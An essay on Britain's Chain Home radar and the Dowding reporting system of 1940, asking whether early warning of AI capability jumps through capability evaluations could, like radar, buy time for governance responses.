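# Chain Home and early warning of AI capability jumps: can advance warning buy time for governance?

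## What was Chain Home, and what is being compared with it?

Chain Home was the line of coastal radar stations that gave Britain early warning of air attack during the Second World War. Its first five stations went into full-time service in 1938, and it had about twenty when war broke out in September 1939. It mattered most during the Battle of Britain, in the summer and autumn of 1940, when Royal Air Force (RAF) fighters stopped the German air force, the Luftwaffe, from winning control of the sky over England.

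Chain Home was a system of radar stations that could detect aircraft but not shoot them down. The RAF's official history, in its chapter *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*, judges that the warning was "equivalent to multiplying our fighter force many times over". Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, in its account of Robert Watson-Watt, the radio scientist behind the system, puts the gain at three times or more. Chain Home was thus a force multiplier, something that lets a given force achieve what a larger one would. The question is how a system that could only detect aircraft had this effect.

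Similar reasoning might apply to artificial intelligence (AI). If someone could detect a sudden gain in AI capabilities before it caused harm, a few regulators and safety staff might achieve what would otherwise take many. Whether that follows depends on what problem Chain Home solved and why that made warning so valuable in 1940.

### The problem before radar

In the early 1930s, a bomber commander could choose the time, target and route of a raid, and no place in England was more than twenty minutes' flight from the coast. *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'* estimates that a fighter might take ten minutes to climb to its operating height. That left at most ten minutes, and less for targets near the sea, to notice the raid, judge its course, telephone an airfield, get pilots into the air and find the bombers.

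RAF planners had been doing this arithmetic for a decade. Alexander's article in *Air Power Review*, *'Despised and Neglected'?*, describes the scheme they drew up in 1923, which put the main belt of fighters thirty-five miles inland so that those waiting on the ground had time to take off and climb to 14,000 feet. A bomber flying at 120 miles an hour takes seventeen and a half minutes to cover thirty-five miles; at 240 it takes less than nine. Bomber speeds had doubled since 1918, according to the chapter *Disarmament and Rearmament* in the official history of Britain's home defence. A commander who could once wait until raiders crossed the coast now had to send up his fighters while the enemy was still some miles out to sea.

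Nobody could see or hear that far. The army tried concrete "acoustic mirrors", one 200 feet long, which focused the sound of distant engines onto microphones. In most conditions they picked up aircraft at only about five miles, a distance that a bomber at 240 miles an hour covers in seventy-five seconds. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Aerial Defence* (1934) mentioned another possibility, which was to move some fighter squadrons back from the south coast. That would give the squadrons a little more time but leave whatever lay in front of them less protected.

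### The exercises of 1934

In July 1934 the RAF staged mock raids on London that involved more than 350 aircraft, according to Squadron Leader P. R. Burchall in The Spectator (1934). The exercises are remembered as proof that defence was hopeless. In the usual account, most of the bombers reached the city without meeting a fighter, the RAF then gave the defenders increasingly good information about where and when the attacks would come, and about 70 per cent of the bombers still got through unhindered. Purbeck Radar, a website on radar history, is less precise, reporting that "well over half" got through even though the defenders knew the routes and targets in advance.

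The defence does better in reports from the time. *War in the Air*, which New Zealand's *Evening Post* printed that September, includes the Air Ministry's own account. An hour after the exercise opened, 36 bombers attacked the Air Ministry building and met no opposition, but that night fighters intercepted 33 of 39 raids. By the end of the exercises, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Attacks on London* (1934), fighters were meeting seven of nine squadrons by day and had met 29 of 40 raids the night before.

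The figures differ partly because they count different things. Under the rules, bomber crews had to hold formation and continue to the target even after fighters had intercepted them, so a bomber that would have been shot down over Kent in a war could still reach London in the exercise. That doesn't explain the claim that 70 per cent came through *unhindered*, which probably describes only part of the exercise.

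Earlier exercises also went better than the legend suggests. Alexander reports that the defenders met half the raids in 1927 and all but nine of fifty-seven daylight raids in 1928. In 1931 fighters that waited on the ground met 83 per cent of daylight raids on London and 46 per cent of night raids. (These figures count raids met, whereas the interception rate in the stricter sense is the share of fighter sorties that meet the enemy.) Alexander concludes that the politician Stanley Baldwin was being disingenuous when he said in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". It was true only that some bombers would always get through.

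Still, the successes depended heavily on clear skies. A *Daily Telegraph* reporter who flew with one bomber squadron in 1934 described crossing the coast above cloud, unseen from the ground. Fighters passed several thousand feet below without noticing the bombers, which then "bombed" Marble Arch through a gap in the cloud. The official report conceded that a real enemy would choose misty nights.

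There was also little time left to save on the ground. An observer's warning could reach headquarters in four seconds, and one squadron took off within a minute of the alarm. Fighters climbed faster every few years. The Hawker Fury of 1931 reached 20,000 feet in under eight minutes, while the fighter of 1918 had needed over ten to reach 10,000 feet. But bombers were getting faster too. The large gain still available was to learn of the raid sooner.

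### Why the RAF could not simply keep fighters in the air

Without earlier warning, the one sure way to have fighters at height when the bombers arrived was to keep them there in standing patrols, rather than have them take off once someone saw a raid. Air Marshal Sir Robert Brooke-Popham, who commanded Britain's air defences in 1933, suggested patrols as one possible answer to faster bombers. The idea was still in the newspapers two years later, when the Ashburton Guardian's *Air Defence* (1935) described patrols under an officer in the air who would spread his force across the sky and direct more fighters up from the ground.

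Patrols use up fuel, engines and pilots even when no one attacks. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fighter can patrol for one hour and then needs two hours on the ground for refuelling, servicing and pilot rest. Keeping twelve fighters in the air then takes thirty-six. Twelve may still be far too few, because the attacker can send his whole force to one place. He also chooses the place, so every area worth defending needs its own patrol for as long as the danger lasts.

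*The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'* concludes that only a gigantic fighter force could have done it, which would have left few resources for guns, tanks or ships and none for bombers. *Disarmament and Rearmament* adds that constant patrolling would soon have worn the squadrons "to a standstill". The Air Staff, the RAF's planning leadership, decided that the real defence was to cripple the enemy's air force over enemy territory. Until the last year of peace, the RAF formed at least two new bomber squadrons for every new fighter squadron.

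### How Chain Home worked

Radar made it possible to detect approaching aircraft while they were still over the sea. In February 1935, Watson-Watt and his colleagues showed that an aircraft reflects enough radio energy for a receiver on the ground to pick up. Years of building and practice followed before the system was needed in combat.

Radar Pages' *The Chain Home radar system*, which reprints a 1985 article by B. T. Neale, describes the principle as floodlighting. Aerials hung between fixed 360-foot steel towers sent short radio pulses over a broad fan of sky, normally twenty-five a second. Any aircraft in the fan scattered a little of each pulse back to a second group of towers, where a receiver showed the echo as a blip on a line across a cathode-ray tube, the kind of screen used in early televisions.

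The position of the blip along the line gave the range. Radio waves travel at about 186,000 miles a second and go out and back, so the distance is that speed multiplied by half the delay. The echo from an aircraft 100 miles away arrives after roughly a thousandth of a second.

The operator found an aircraft's bearing by comparing the signals from different aerials. The receiving towers carried crossed pairs, one aerial lying north–south and the other east–west, and the echo's direction determined which picked it up more strongly. The operator turned a dial called a goniometer until the blip shrank to its minimum, then read the bearing off the scale. An aircraft in the opposite direction would have given the same reading, so to tell the two apart, the operator switched in a reflector behind the aerials and watched whether the signal grew or faded.

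Chain Home measured height in much the same way, using aerials 215 and 95 feet above the ground. The ratio of the two signals gave the aircraft's angle of elevation, θ. Neale's article on Radar Pages gives the height in feet as 5,280 × (R sin θ + R²/10,000), where R is the range in miles and the second term corrects for the curve of the Earth. An aircraft 50 miles out at an elevation of three degrees is therefore flying at about 15,100 feet, including a correction of about 1,300 feet.

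By the outbreak of war, the stations could detect aircraft at medium heights about 100 miles from the shore. (The RAF Museum's *RADAR* gives a maximum of 200 miles, which is also where the scale on the operator's screen ended, but 100 is the better working figure.) A raid flying at 240 miles an hour would take twenty-five minutes to cover those 100 miles. That was enough warning for the most exposed parts of England, which would otherwise have had almost none.

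The system had large blind spots. Cover was poor below about two degrees of elevation, or nearly 3,900 feet at twenty miles, so a low-flying raider could come close before it showed on the screen. From 1939 the RAF added Chain Home Low stations, whose narrow rotating beams could detect low-flying aircraft but couldn't measure their height. Chain Home also could detect aircraft only out to sea. Once a raid had crossed the coast, Observer Corps volunteers followed it by eye and ear, which worked well by day but badly at night or in poor visibility. Operators also sometimes misread a raid's height or size, and according to the RAF Museum, these errors occasionally put fighter pilots in danger.

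Even so, fighters could now wait on the ground until an attack was detected and still take off in time to meet it. Shields, in *The Battle of Britain*, another *Air Power Review* article, describes the gain as concentration, because the RAF could gather its effort at the right time and place instead of squandering it on patrols. Chain Home freed fighters that patrols would have tied up, though it added none to the force. How many it freed has to be measured.

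### The comparison with AI

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A *capability jump* is a gain in what AI systems can do that is much larger or earlier than the previous trend implied. It would be a jump, for example, if models had been improving slowly at breaking into computer networks and a new one suddenly did it as well as a skilled professional.

A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, especially in dangerous areas such as cyberattack or biology. A *governance response* is any measure a government or an AI developer takes because of the results of such a test or some other sign. Examples include delaying a release, restricting who may use the model, guarding it more closely against theft, and changing the law.

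In the comparison, the capability jump corresponds to the raid, evaluation to radar, and the governance response to the fighters. Standing patrols roughly correspond to precautions that apply at full strength to every model all the time, such as a long compulsory delay before each release. Those precautions might work, but they would use up a great deal of money, expert staff and political goodwill, mostly on models that turn out to be harmless. The argument for early warning as a force multiplier in AI governance is that if evaluators could spot the dangerous jumps early and reliably, governments and developers could hold the heavier measures in reserve and still act in time.

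The *warning time* is the interval between the first usable sign of an event and its harmful effect. The *response time* is how long it takes to report the sign, decide what to do and carry out the response. Warning leaves time to respond only if the warning time is longer than the response time. The response was already quick, so Chain Home met this condition by lengthening the warning time.

Two differences put the comparison in doubt, and the first is timescale. Radar gave minutes of warning, which could be enough because a squadron could take off in one or two. Governments seldom do anything in minutes, and a new law can take years. A warning about AI would have to come correspondingly earlier to be as useful, and it isn't obvious that any test of a model can give that much notice.

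The other difference is that the users of radar already knew what to do. When bombers approached the coast, the response was to send up fighters, and in 1940 the fighters existed, the pilots had trained, and the commander had the authority to launch them. When people learn that a model has become much better at biology, there is no single obvious response. They may disagree about whether the finding is dangerous, who should act, and what they should do. More warning doesn't settle those questions by itself, and a government without a plan may use up six months' warning writing one.

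## How did a radar echo become an interception?

The echo on a Chain Home operator's screen gave a range, a rough bearing and an estimate of height and the number of aircraft. The operator could not speak to pilots, so people in several rooms had to pass this information on by telephone before anyone could use it to steer a fighter. Historians call this network of reporting, filtering and control the Dowding system, after Air Chief Marshal Sir Hugh Dowding, who led RAF Fighter Command from 1936 until shortly after the Battle of Britain.

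One raid serves as an example. On the morning of 15 September 1940, twenty-seven Dornier 17 bombers set out from airfields north of Paris to attack a railway junction at Battersea, in London. According to the historian Alfred Price's reconstruction of the day's fighting in *Air Power Review*, thick cloud broke up their formation as they climbed. The leader circled for several minutes to regroup them, two bombers went home, and the other twenty-five flew on to meet their fighter escort over the Pas de Calais, the stretch of French coast nearest England.

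### From the station to the filter room

In his 1941 despatch on the battle, Dowding put the average effective range of a Chain Home station at about 80 miles, less than the usual figure of 100. The stations stood about 30 miles apart, so operators at several of them could pick up the same formation over the Pas de Calais, but they would seldom have agreed about where it was. A station's measurement of range was accurate to within a mile or two, according to the Air Ministry's *Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), but the error in bearing could easily put an aircraft 10 or 20 miles from its true position.

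Operators telephoned their plots to the filter room at Bentley Priory, Fighter Command's headquarters on the north-western edge of London. The researchers had first tried an automatic device, but according to Radar Pages it was so unreliable that they soon switched to the telephone. In the filter room, staff around a large map relied on the ranges and used the bearings as little as possible, a method they called range-cutting.

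Suppose two stations stand 30 miles apart on a straight coast, and operators report an aircraft 50 miles from the first and 40 miles from the second. The filterer draws an arc around each station at the reported range. The arcs cross 40 miles straight out to sea from the second station, because 30, 40 and 50 are the sides of a right-angled triangle. They also cross at a matching point inland, which the filterer can rule out because the stations faced the sea. If the 50-mile range is a mile too short or too long, the crossing moves by about 1.7 miles. A bearing error of 15 degrees at 50 miles would move the plotted position by about 13 miles.

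This worked well with one raid but less well with several. If three formations were in range, each of the two stations reported three ranges, and the two sets of arcs could cross in nine places out at sea. Only three of those crossings had aircraft at them. To pick them out, the filterer had to rely on the poor bearings or on where each raid had been a minute before.

Height was harder still to measure. Operators could do it without ambiguity only when an aircraft was between about 1.5 and 6 degrees above the horizon, and even then two stations often disagreed. Civilian scientists who stood beside the filterers taught them to reject readings that were probably wrong. In one case the reports on a single Dornier contradicted each other, and one direct reading put it at 5,000 feet. The scientist on duty settled on 18,000, and fighters found it there. The filterers had little more than rules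 of thumb for estimating the number of aircraft. If one station reported one aircraft and another reported three, they took the higher figure. Dowding admitted that estimates of a raid's size were sometimes wrong by 300 or 400 per cent.

He thought that telling friend from enemy was the filter room's hardest and most important task. Liaison officers from the RAF's bomber and coastal forces sat in the room with details of their own forces' flights, and during 1940 British aircraft began to carry a device that altered their echo recognisably. The device was never wholly reliable. When researchers checked in July 1941, 73 per cent of friendly aircraft gave the signal, and according to the Air Ministry history the true figure was almost certainly lower.

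The filterers reduced the stations' reports to a single track with one position, height, strength and identity. They removed duplicate plots and also any sign of disagreement between stations, so a commander further down the line saw one figure for the size of a raid, even when the stations' estimates had differed widely.

### Who could decide what

Staff called tellers read each track over direct telephone lines to Dowding's operations room next door and, at the same moment, to the regional groups and local sectors that needed it. No. 11 Group, under Air Vice-Marshal Keith Park, defended London and the south-east, and No. 12 Group, under Air Vice-Marshal Trafford Leigh-Mallory, defended the Midlands. Each group contained several sectors, each with a control room that directed a few squadrons. Plotters in all these rooms moved counters across a table map. The counters came in three colours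 for successive five-minute periods, and the plotters removed each one after fifteen minutes so that nobody sent fighters after a raid that had moved on.

Dowding thought it impossible to direct the fighting from headquarters. His staff decided whether a formation was hostile and, in doubtful cases, which group should deal with it. The group commander decided which sector would meet the raid and how many fighters to send. The sector commander picked the squadrons and steered them. Once the pilots could see the enemy, the squadron leader chose how to attack. Each level worked from a smaller map than the one above, and the pilot heard little except a course and a height.

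*Battle of Britain Ops Room* (2020), an Imperial War Museums guide to the control room at Duxford in Cambridgeshire, gives an example from the second attack on London that day. 12 Group's headquarters called Duxford at 14.05. Bentley Priory wanted Duxford's five squadrons over Hornchurch, east of London, because a large raid was nearing the coast between Dungeness and Dover and 11 Group was already sending up everything it had. Price writes that Park's force was at full stretch by 14.25.

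Headquarters used the same tracks to sound the air-raid sirens. When a raid was twenty minutes' flight from a district, an officer sent a private caution to its police and fire stations. He ordered the public alarm only if the threat remained about five minutes later, so a mistaken caution did very little harm.

Once the Dorniers had crossed the coast near Folkestone, the controllers depended on the Observer Corps to track them. The RAF says the Corps had 30,000 people, mostly civilian volunteers, at a thousand posts. Their reports bypassed the filter room and went to the Corps' own centres, where staff plotted them and passed them to the sectors and groups, which told headquarters.

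Even in clear weather, observers could seldom judge the size or type of a very high formation, and nobody in the chain could tell what the aircraft were carrying. On 15 September, twenty-one Messerschmitt 109 fighters carrying bombs flew ahead of the Dorniers. They looked like an ordinary fighter patrol, which RAF pilots had learned to leave alone, and they bombed several south London boroughs without meeting any British fighters. That month Park began sending up a lone Spitfire to shadow raids and report by radio.

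### Steering the fighters

To intercept a raid, the sector controller needed to know where his own fighters were. Selected aircraft automatically transmitted a radio signal for fifteen seconds of every minute. Two or three ground stations took bearings on it, and the point where the bearings crossed gave the fighters' position almost at once. Some newer sectors lacked this equipment, so their controllers had to estimate the position from the speed and course they had ordered, which was accurate only if they had judged the wind correctly.

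Pilots received their orders in a simple code. "Vector 230" meant fly on a course of 230 degrees, and "angels 18" meant fly at 18,000 feet. Dowding knew that the Germans might be listening, but a code complicated enough to defeat them would have needed a written key in the cockpit. When the Germans seemed to be using the heights they overheard, he had controllers add a hidden 3,000 feet, so that "angels 18" meant 21,000 feet. More than once, German fighters arriving to dive on a British patrol were attacked from above.

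The RAF worked out how to guide fighters this way before it had radar to do it with. In July 1936 Henry Tizard, the scientist who chaired the Air Ministry's committee on air defence, wanted to know how long an interception would take if controllers learned a bomber's approximate position when it was ten minutes from the coast. Trials began at Biggin Hill in Kent that August. *Doing 'All We Can To Help Mr Tizard'*, Campbell's article about her father Sholto Douglas, who organised the trials for the Air Ministry, gives the results. When the bombers flew a straight course from a known starting point at an agreed height, fighters intercepted them on 26 of 28 runs. The bombers were then allowed to change course, and later height and speed as well. Controllers had to keep working out new courses for the fighters, and some interceptions failed. By April 1937, they had brought fighters to within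 three miles of a manoeuvring bomber in 17 of 20 trials.

The second result is less complete than the first, because a pilot three miles from a bomber still has to see it. Some of the aircraft playing the bombers were also very slow. The team had no radar until after April 1937, so the trials showed how well controllers could use accurate aircraft positions, but not whether radar could supply them. Still, officers had begun practising interceptions three years before the war, before they had radar warnings to act on.

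The RAF tried calculating instruments, but experienced controllers did better by eye, using a rule supplied by Tizard. The controller pictured a line joining the fighter to the bomber and judged the angle, θ, between that line and the bomber's course. He then sent the fighter off at the same angle from the other end, on the same side of the line. The two courses formed the equal sides of an isosceles triangle, so both aircraft had the same distance to fly to the point where their courses crossed. If they started d miles apart, that distance was d/(2 cos θ) miles.

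Suppose the fighter and the bomber are 40 miles apart and the bomber's course makes an angle of 60 degrees with the line between them. Each has 40 miles to fly, which takes ten minutes at 240 miles an hour. After five minutes, the bomber turns 15 degrees towards the fighter. The gap has shrunk to 20 miles and the angle is now 45 degrees, so the controller turns the fighter to match. They meet about 14 miles further on, three and a half minutes later. A faster fighter arrives early and waits. But if the angle reaches 90 degrees, the two courses run parallel and never cross. Once a bomber has flown past, a fighter can catch it only by chasing it at a higher speed.

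### The time budget

According to Dowding's despatch, operators could expect a first echo at 80 miles. Price gives the Dorniers' cruising speed as 180 miles an hour, at which they would cover that distance in about 27 minutes. The despatch also defines the states of preparedness in which squadrons waited on the ground: "available" meant airborne within twenty minutes, "readiness" within five and "stand-by" within two.

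The rest of the calculation assumes four minutes for several plots to reach the filter room and become a track, one minute for the group commander to give an order, fifteen for a squadron to form up and climb to 20,000 feet, and another five for it to close with the enemy. In practice fighters did some of the closing while they climbed, so a good controller could save a few minutes. For a squadron at readiness and a raid flying straight towards the coast in still air, the sequence would run as follows.

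| Minutes after first echo | Stage | Position of the raid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First echo | 80 miles from the English coast |
| 4 | Track reaches group and sector | 68 miles from the coast |
| 5 | Group orders a squadron up | 65 miles from the coast |
| 10 | Squadron is airborne | 50 miles from the coast |
| 25 | Squadron reaches 20,000 feet | 5 miles from the coast |
| 30 | Contact | 10 miles inland |

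London is about 60 miles from Folkestone, so the fighters would meet this raid about seventeen minutes before it reached the capital. They would have time to defend London but would be too late to defend Dover.

Where a squadron met the raid depended heavily on its state of preparedness. A squadron that was merely available would make contact 55 miles inland, almost over London, whereas one at stand-by would make contact a mile inside the coast. But stand-by meant pilots sitting in their cockpits, which they could not keep up all day. It was similar to a standing patrol but used fewer resources. The enemy's speed mattered too. At 240 miles an hour, the raid in the table would be 40 miles inland when the squadron at readiness met it.

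Uncertainty could use up more time than any of this. An echo over France didn't show where a formation was going, or whether it was coming at all. Park (1940) reported to Dowding in *German Air Attacks on England* that in August the Germans usually attacked the Kent coast first to draw up his fighters, then sent the main raid against the south coast thirty or forty minutes later. His main problem was to decide which attack was the diversion, using radar reports that had become very unreliable after the Germans bombed the stations. Dowding described large formations that turned back before reaching the coast and returned half an hour later, as the defenders were landing.

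A careful controller might therefore wait. If he gives the order only when the bombers leave the French coast, about 25 miles from Folkestone, his squadron makes contact twenty-five minutes later, when the bombers are 50 miles inland and about three minutes from London. Waiting to be sure could use up the twenty-odd minutes that radar gained over the old methods.

On 15 September a strong headwind gave the defenders much more time than usual. It blew from the north-west at about 90 miles an hour and halved the Dorniers' ground speed, so the 85 miles from the French coast to London took nearly an hour instead of under thirty minutes. Three Spitfire squadrons were in action by 11.50, soon after the raid crossed the coast, and six Hurricane squadrons followed in pairs as it crossed Kent. These squadrons shot down none of the bombers on the way in, but the German escorts ran low on fuel and had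 to turn for home. Twelve fresh squadrons with 131 fighters were waiting at the right height over the eastern edge of London, and six of the twenty-five bombers did not return.

A few weeks later, the Germans began sending fighters with bombs at very great heights. Many of these raids escaped detection or appeared on the plotting tables too late for British fighters to climb to meet them. Park had to return to standing patrols, keeping fighters at about 16,000 feet, ready to climb further. Dowding wrote that these patrols "cut at the roots" of his system.

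### Pairs or wings

Because he had so little time, Park usually sent his squadrons up singly or in pairs. A larger formation, or wing, had to gather aircraft from two or more airfields, and a Dornier could fly another fifteen miles for every five minutes the wing spent circling. Dowding had regularly used four squadrons together over Dunkirk, where his fighters could choose their timing and assemble on the way out. But he believed that if Park had tried the same over Kent, many more bombers would have reached their targets unopposed.

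Leigh-Mallory disagreed. He thought that three or more squadrons attacking together as a wing would destroy more of the enemy and lose fewer of their own, and he wanted the Duxford wing to fight over Park's area. *'Dowding should go'*, a doctoral thesis (Ray, 1992), shows from the files that the quarrel began before the battle. In 1938 Sholto Douglas told a colleague that it was "immaterial in the long view" whether a bomber fell before or after it dropped its bombs, so long as enemy losses made the attacks dwindle. In March 1939 the then commander of 11 Group asked Dowding about the principle that wiping out a few raids was better than meeting as many as possible. Dowding replied that sending up too many fighters at once would leave them on the ground refuelling when the real attack came. In August 1939 his staff, including Park, advised against experiments with wings, partly because pilots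 had not yet practised properly even with single squadrons.

The two sides disagreed about aims as well as timing. Park wanted to stop the bombs from falling, while Douglas and Leigh-Mallory wanted above all to destroy bombers. In late August Park's aim made more sense, because the targets were his own airfields. He reported extensive damage to six of his seven sector stations, and a raid that got through to one of them weakened the next day's defence. After the Germans turned to London on 7 September, the bombs that fell because of a late interception destroyed Londoners' houses rather than RAF control rooms.

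The record of the wings in action is mixed. On 15 September the Duxford wing arrived over London with fifty-five fighters, and the crews of the battered Dorniers found the sight so demoralising that the official German analysis described formations of up to eighty. But the wing, like the other defenders, benefited from a headwind that by Price's reckoning gave them an extra half hour. In the second half of October Park counted ten large formations from Duxford, of which nine did not meet the enemy and the tenth shot down one fighter. Park was not a neutral witness, and high-flying fighters were the hardest targets. Even so, both results are what one would expect from the time budget. The Battle of Britain Memorial's *15th October 1940* quotes Park's instructions from that month, in which he preferred one squadron above the enemy to a wing "crawling up below".

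Ray lays much of the blame on Dowding, who had let each group run its own battle without settling what should happen when two groups fought the same one. Park assumed that 12 Group's fighters were there to reinforce him when he asked, while Leigh-Mallory assumed that they could operate over 11 Group's area in their own right. A conference after the 1939 exercises had identified handing over raids between groups as a particular difficulty, but nobody had solved it a year later. Delegation made the system fast, but it also let a dispute between two commanders run for months when Dowding did not step in.

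### How the system learned, and where it choked

Scientists from the radar research station at Bawdsey, on the Suffolk coast, had been working at Fighter Command's headquarters since the summer of 1939. They called their work operational research. From October 1939, when German bombers raided the Firth of Forth, they analysed almost every failure to intercept a daylight raid. Most of the early raids were small, so the researchers could usually trace mistakes to their causes one at a time. Attacks on lightships off the Wash, for instance, showed how much the gap in low-altitude cover mattered, and that operators needed a regular search routine.

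Many of the remedies had little to do with radar. The first filterers were non-commissioned wireless operators, who lacked the authority to overrule people at the stations, so the researchers persuaded Fighter Command to use officers instead. The selection board believed that stockbrokers would make the best filterers. The researchers were dissatisfied with the results and devised tests of intelligence and character with psychologists at Cambridge. They also convinced Fighter Command that each station should shut down for an hour's maintenance every day, because an expected gap did less harm than random breakdowns.

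The control rooms were also vulnerable to bombing. Park reported that by 12 September, direct hits or cut telephone cables had put sector control rooms out of action three times. The emergency rooms were too small and had too few lines to control three squadrons each. For about a week around the start of September, these losses made it much harder to direct squadrons against massed attacks. Biggin Hill, where the method had begun, could operate only one squadron, and neighbouring sectors had to control the other two.

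Plots for most of the coast went through a single filter room, and in the mass raids of late summer they came in faster than people could report, plot and reconcile them. Sometimes the staff had to ask stations to stop reporting. Fighter Command asked the researchers to find the weakest part of the system, and three of them, F. L. Sawyer, L. G. H. Huxley and E. C. Williams, wrote a report based on tests of how much operators, tellers and plotters could handle. They proposed a simpler way of reporting crowded skies, a trained officer at each station to control what went out, and separate filter rooms for the groups.

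The last proposal was already partly in effect, since the west of England and the far north had begun to do their own filtering as new stations opened there. Dowding resisted the change for the rest of the coast. Moving the filter room would have relieved the overload and removed a single point of failure, but it would also have meant drawing new boundaries across the chain and rerouting telephone lines during the battle. The Air Staff overruled him on 1 October, and he then delayed the move until all his fighters carried the new identification device.

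## By how much did early warning multiply the fighter force?

Published estimates of the multiplier range from about two to twenty. The official historians wrote of "many times over" but gave no number. The estimates differ mostly because they measure different things. Some writers count the fighters that warning released from patrols, while others count how often a fighter sent against a raid found it. A multiplier also needs a baseline, and few of these writers explain what the RAF would have done without radar.

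### At least three times

The claim of a threefold gain comes from a life of Watson-Watt on Radar Pages, which Robert Hanbury Brown wrote for an engineering journal in February 1994. Hanbury Brown had worked on the radar under Watson-Watt, as the most junior member of staff at Bawdsey in 1936, and wrote about him with open affection. He credited the gain to the end of standing patrols but gave no calculation.

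The factor of three could come from the limits of patrolling. If patrols can keep only a third of the force in the air, warning lets the other two-thirds be ready as well when the raid comes, which triples the number of fighters available. "At least" would then allow for patrols guarding the wrong stretch of coast. Hanbury Brown may have reached his figure some other way, but it is clearly a figure for the number of fighters free to meet a given raid, some of which may still miss it.

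The comparison is also a little artificial, because by 1940 nobody proposed to defend Britain with patrols. Without radar, the RAF would probably have kept its squadrons on the ground and sent them up when observers on the coast reported a raid. That had worked quite well for London by day in the 1931 exercises, when bombers were slow. It would have worked much less well against the faster bombers of 1940 and could have done almost nothing for Dover or Portsmouth. Compared with this alternative, the gain from radar was modest for a target far inland and enormous for a port.

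### More than twice

Popular accounts often say that early warning had the same effect as more than doubling the number of fighters in Fighter Command. They base this on the interception rate, which they say rose from between 30 and 50 per cent of sorties before the battle to about 90 per cent during it. At 90 per cent, 100 sorties bring 90 fighters into contact with the enemy. The same result takes 180 sorties at 50 per cent and 300 at 30 per cent, so the improvement is equivalent to flying between 1.8 and 3 times as many sorties.

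The percentages come from a pamphlet the Air Ministry (1941) published the year after the battle. According to its author, the RAF had considered 30 per cent satisfactory and 50 per cent very good in practice exercises before the war, and the figure rose to 75, 90 and sometimes 100 per cent in the battle. He gave no table or average. Later writers reported the 90 per cent as an average, and some attributed the 30 and 50 per cent to the fighting over France in 1940 instead of the exercises.

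It isn't clear what the percentages measure. The pamphlet's only worked example is 27 September, when 11 Group ordered up 21 squadrons and all 21 reported sighting the enemy. By that measure, a squadron succeeds if it sees the raid, even if half its pilots never get within range. The surviving results from earlier exercises mostly count the raids met instead. If ten squadrons chase the day's only raid and one finds it, the success rate is 100% counted by raids but 10% counted by squadrons.

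The baseline may also have included radar. According to the Air Ministry's 1963 history of operational research, the radar researchers at Bawdsey took part in the annual air exercises from 1936 until the war, and five stations supplied warnings in the exercise of August 1938. Radar was still secret in 1941, so the pamphlet's author wrote only that information came from "a variety of methods". If his 30 and 50 per cent come from the exercises of the late 1930s, both figures in the comparison include radar, and the factor of 1.8 to 3 would measure what the RAF gained from practice, more stations and better filtering. If they come from the 1920s or early 1930s, they are hard to reconcile with the recorded results, which were often better.

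The pamphlet was also wartime publicity. It stated that 180 German aircraft "are known to have been destroyed" on 15 August, but German records later showed a loss of about 75. Its interception figures are round numbers, so although they are good evidence that controllers brought most squadrons into contact, they are too unreliable to support an exact ratio.

### Ten times, or twenty

The largest estimate, from a Lancaster University web page about the wartime scientists who advised the RAF, is that radar raised the chance of intercepting enemy aircraft tenfold and the operational research sections then doubled it again. The page gives no source for this beyond the phrase "it has been estimated".

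The estimate may have come from any of several people, or from one of the wartime reports now in the National Archives at Kew. As it stands, nobody can check who made it or what they counted. The physicist Patrick Blackett is the best-known name in wartime operational research, but the bibliography in *The Origins of OR*, compiled for INFORMS, the American professional society in that field, describes him as only "tangentially connected" to the radar work. Harold Larnder was much closer to it because he led the scientists at Fighter Command's headquarters. *The Origin of Operational Research* (Larnder, 1984) is his own account of how the subject began. Among historians' work, *The air defence of Great Britain, 1920–1940* (Kirby and Capey, 1997) assesses what operational research contributed to the battle, and *Operations research in World War 2* (Kirby, 2007) is a later article on Fighter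 Command.

A chance cannot exceed 100 per cent, so one that rose twentyfold must have started at 5 per cent or less. That is far below the results of the pre-war exercises, in which coastal observers were already reporting raids. It is more believable as the chance that a pilot on patrol with no information would happen to meet a raid.

On that reading, the tenfold estimate and the pamphlet's percentages can both be right. If the uninformed patrol's chance was 4.5 per cent, radar would multiply it by ten, to 45 per cent, and operational research would double that to 90. The 45 per cent falls within the exercises' range of 30 to 50 per cent, as expected if those exercises used radar but came before most of the scientists' improvements. This is a conjecture, and the fit could be a coincidence.

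A doubling from operational research is plausible. In 1938 a small team at Bawdsey under E. C. Williams had aircraft fly test routes, reproduced the filtered tracks on paper and worked out each station's direction-finding errors. They also found that RAF staff who had watched the screens for two or three hours a day over six months did better than the scientists, who knew the equipment but lacked the practice. Such gains took few resources and applied to every raid. But the team at Fighter Command did not become an "operational research section" until June 1941, so the estimate may cover a longer period than the summer of 1940, and perhaps night fighting too.

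### An illustrative day

An invented example shows how availability and interception rates combine. Suppose the RAF has 600 fighters, each able to fly for three hours in a fifteen-hour summer day, and the enemy may come by any of five routes. Without early warning, the RAF patrols all five routes all day. Its 1,800 flying hours keep 120 fighters in the air at any moment, 24 on each route. When a raid comes by one route, the 96 fighters on the other four are in the wrong place.

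With warning, the fighters can wait on the ground. Suppose 40 per cent of them, or 240 aircraft, are at readiness when the raid appears, and half of those are near enough to reach it in time. The raid then faces 120 fighters instead of 24, five times as many.

If 40 per cent of the patrols on the right route find the raid, about ten fighters make contact. If 90 per cent of the fighters sent up under radar direction find it, 108 do. That is about eleven times as many, because five times as many fighters are available and each is 2.25 times as likely to find the raid.

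Early warning multiplies the number of fighters available against one raid by *r* × *g* × *D* × *k* ÷ *h*, where *r* is the share of the force at readiness, *g* is the share of those within reach, *D* is the length of the day in hours, *k* is the number of routes and *h* is the hours that each fighter can fly. The next table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

| Change to the example | Gain in fighters available | Gain in fighters that find the raid |
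|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 11.3 |
| Each fighter can fly five hours a day | 3 | 6.8 |
| A third of the force is at readiness | 4.2 | 9.4 |
| Only a quarter of the ready fighters are within reach | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| There are ten routes to guard | 10 | 22.5 |
| Patrols on the right route find the raid 75 per cent of the time | 5 | 6 |
| The enemy comes by all five routes at once | 2 | 4.5 |

Changing one assumption can move the estimate across nearly the whole range of published figures. The number of routes matters most, and it represents how much the attacker gains by choosing where to strike. It is also the hardest assumption to estimate, because the sky over the Channel has no separate lanes. An attacker who comes from every direction at once gives up the advantage of choosing, so every patrol is in the right place.

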